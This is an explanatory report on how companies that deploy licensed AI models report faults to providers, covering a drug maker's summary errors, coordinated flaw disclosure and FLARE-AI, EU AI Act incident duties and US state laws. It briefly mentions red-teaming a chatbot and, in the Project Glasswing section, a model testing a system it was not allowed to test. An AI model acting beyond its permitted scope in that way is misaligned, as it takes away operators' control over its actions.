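The best evidence of the fault is the nurse's report together with the faulty summary, but the report contains a patient's medical details. If the drug maker has a zero-retention agreement, the provider has no copy of its own to examine. The agreement protects patients, but it means the drug maker must supply all the evidence.

The drug maker could replace the patient's details with invented ones and check whether the fault still occurs. This will often work if the fault involves similar medicine names, but it may not if the fault depends on something the staff removed or tidied up, such as the layout of the original form.

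Consulting firms have an additional problem because the documents often belong to a client. A firm that finds a fault while working on a confidential takeover may not be able to reveal even which industry the documents concern. Pratt and Tanjaya describe the same difficulty for companies that build applications in general, which have data on how models perform in use but may be unable to share it with the model's provider because of privacy rules and competition.

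Fear of liability can also discourage reports. An email to the provider is written proof that the drug maker knew its assistant was leaving out medicines. If a patient later came to harm, a lawyer could ask why the company had kept using it. But staying silent offers limited protection, because the company's own test records would also show that it knew. Restricting the assistant first and then reporting the fault is safer.

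Some providers' terms may restrict the tests that would reveal a fault. Comparing a model's summaries with the original reports should cause no trouble, but a company that sends hundreds of attacks to its own chatbot may look like an attacker to the provider, which monitors for misuse. The company should therefore get written permission before red teaming, and that permission should also cover its outside testers.

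The main obstacle may be that companies have little reason to report the faults they find. Once the drug maker has added a check for missing medicines, it has solved its own problem. Reporting the fault takes more of the pharmacists' time and also helps competitors. Providers could change this by paying for useful reports of ordinary errors, as they already do for some security flaws, or by crediting customers' bills.

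### Proposals for coordinated flaw disclosure

In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before making the flaw public. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on AI developers to build a similar process, summarising a paper with 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security. The paper's workshop version, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes bug bounties for AI, coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers, and report forms that help developers sort reports quickly. The conference version, *Position*, also proposes standard rules of engagement for researchers.

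The proposals were aimed mainly at independent researchers, but some would also help companies. If the drug maker found that three providers' models all confused similar medicine names, it could send one report to a coordination centre instead of a separate report to each provider. Standard rules of engagement could also specify which tests a customer may run. The drug maker would still need protection for confidential documents, which is a smaller problem for researchers who write their own test prompts.

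FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form available as an early demonstration, is an attempt to put these proposals into practice. The person reporting a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

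The drug maker could answer "no" to all three questions if its pharmacists had caught every missing medicine. It could still file the report with FLARE-AI, which accepts hazards as well as incidents and attacks. The report can have up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The drug maker could download the finished report and send it itself, or have FLARE-AI send it to the developers, security agencies and databases it selects. By default, FLARE-AI does not store the report on its own servers.

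OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. This is progress since the 2025 proposals, but it does not oblige developers to fix anything. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaws.

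It is also too early to know whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tried prototypes using real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes such as clearer wording and "unknown" options. This suggests the form became easier to use, but Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and response times to future research.

Ordinary corporate customers had little part in the design. The 32 organisations consulted include AI developers, universities, security bodies and incident databases, but no drug makers, consumer goods companies or Big Four consulting firms. Longpre and colleagues also leave for later work the flaws that spread through API connections. A deployer is most likely to need help with those flaws, because it has to work out which company in the chain can fix them.

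### Who must report to whom under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but the reports may never reach the company that trained the model. Under the Act, a company is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A drug maker that builds an assistant on a licensed model is therefore both the provider and the deployer of that assistant, while OpenAI or Anthropic would be the provider of the model.

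Several of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), these include systems for specified uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. A tool that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, but an assistant that summarises side-effect reports for trained staff probably would not.

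Suppose the drug maker builds such a tool on the same licensed model and discovers that the tool has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. If this counts as a serious incident, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the drug maker to immediately inform first the tool's provider and then the authorities. But the drug maker is the tool's provider, so it would be informing itself. If it had bought the tool from a software company, it would have to inform that company. In either case, Article 26 does not require anyone to inform the company that trained the model.

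When a deployer uses a finished product from OpenAI or Anthropic, the same company provides both the system and the model. This can change if the deployer repurposes the product. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the system's provider. If the drug maker turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, it would become the provider of that tool, and the original provider would lose that role for it.

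Under Article 25, information flows mostly from the supplier to the customer. The original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and must give it documents and technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

A company that provides a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the supplier of its AI model, specifying the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The drug maker could use this negotiation to add a named contact for faults and a deadline for replies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added fines for breaching these duties under Article 25.

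The amendments also changed several dates. The table follows *Article 113*, a copy of the current text published by Holistic AI, the company that helps Unilever assess AI risks.

| Article | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Makes suppliers help companies that provide high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
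| 26 | Makes deployers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the system's provider and the authorities | The same dates as Article 25 |
| 55 | Makes providers of the most advanced models report serious incidents to the AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Makes providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities | 2 August 2026 |
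| 89 | Lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider | 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 takes effect before the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is hard to see which systems its duty could cover until then. Even after that, systems already in use will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that the drug maker launches in early 2027 could therefore remain outside these rules for years, depending on whether an update to the licensed model counts as a significant change.

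Once Article 73 applies to a system, its provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for the most widespread cases. A deployer that cannot reach the provider has to report the incident itself. Draft guidance from the European Commission would treat a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

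The system's provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The licensed model may change in the meantime, so the company should save the inputs, outputs, settings and model version as soon as it discovers the incident.

A report could still reach the model's provider indirectly. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. The AI Office could ask OpenAI about a fault that a Spanish hospital had reported to its national authority, but Article 73 does not require the Commission to do so. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early among the aims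 of the reporting duty. Sending the provider a copy of the report directly would serve that aim better.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This gives providers a reason to take customers' reports seriously, because a report may describe an incident they must pass on. Article 55 does not require customers to send those reports, and it covers only serious incidents.

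Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission about its provider under Article 89 of the EU AI Act. The complaint must identify which part of the Act the provider has broken, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*. This may rule out a complaint about a model that drops a medicine from 6 per cent of summaries, because that fault may not break any rule.

Complaining also carries a commercial risk. The European Commission promises confidentiality, but the company complained about can get access to the file to defend itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026). The Commission keeps personal data in the file for 10 years after closing it. A small software company that depends on one model may decide that a complaint is not worth risking its relationship with the provider. The Commission also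 has an anonymous whistleblower tool for eligible people with professional links to AI providers or deployers.

### California and New York

US state laws on frontier AI put the duty to report on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large frontier developers 72 hours. A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Many drug makers earn more than that, but licensing a model does not make them frontier developers.

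So neither law requires an ordinary customer to report an incident. SB 53 does provide for a state reporting channel open to the public as well as developers, but it defines critical safety incidents in terms of dangers such as catastrophic harm and loss of control over a model. A summary that omitted a medicine would not normally qualify, even if the omission harmed a patient, though the drug maker may have separate duties under medicines law.

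### How much providers reveal about incidents and feedback

Customers would have more reason to report faults if they could see what providers did with earlier reports. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The review drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and rated progress between 2025 and 2026.

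| Practice | Progress by the leading organisations | Progress by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about use | Significant | Limited or moderate; the summary gives both |
| Sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings describe how much an organisation improved, so a "moderate" rating does not mean that it now shares a moderate amount. They also cover only public information, so a provider could answer its corporate customers promptly in private and still receive a low rating.

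The review found that the public knows more than before about how people use AI, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are. Some providers voluntarily report security incidents, but broader harms to users often go unreported. Providers also put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on other safety concerns. Similarly, most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined suit security researchers better than experts in other fields, such as pharmacists.

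Pratt and Tanjaya had found a year earlier that providers offered email addresses, feedback forms and community forums but disclosed little about what happened after someone used them, so outsiders cannot tell how often a customer's finding changes a model. If OpenAI retrained a model because a drug maker had complained about missing medicines, the change might appear only as better performance on medical text.

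Well-documented cases in which a company outside the AI industry got a provider to change a model are hard to find. The best-known disclosure at a large deployer, CodeWall's report on Lilli, went to McKinsey because the flaw was in McKinsey's own application.

Each year, a provider could publish how many faults customers reported, how many it reproduced and how many it fixed, without naming any customers. This would show customers which kinds of report are worth the effort.

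### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's board

Some companies have closer links to a provider than ordinary customers do. Anthropic, for example, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Participants could learn a lot from using the model, including which flaws it misses and whether it stays within its instructions.

The programme's main purpose is to make the participants' software more secure. If a bank uses Mythos to find a bug in its payment system, the bank has to fix its own code. Anthropic may learn from the finding how capable the model is, but the bug is not a fault in the model. A report that Mythos had tested a system it was not allowed to test would reveal such a fault. Anthropic's stated purpose for the programme does not show how often participants send reports of this kind or what Anthropic does with them.

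Novartis has a different kind of link, because its chief executive sits on Anthropic's board. A director can ask how Anthropic handles customers' safety reports or whether it has enough staff to investigate them. Asking could help every drug maker that uses Claude. But directors have a duty to the company they oversee, and a director who also runs one of its customers has to avoid favoring that customer.

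Board discussions are normally confidential, so the seat alone is not evidence that Novartis's findings reach Anthropic's engineers. A board is also a poor place to discuss one faulty summary. If Novartis's drug-safety staff found that Claude was leaving medicines out of summaries, they would still need to send Anthropic an example its engineers could reproduce.
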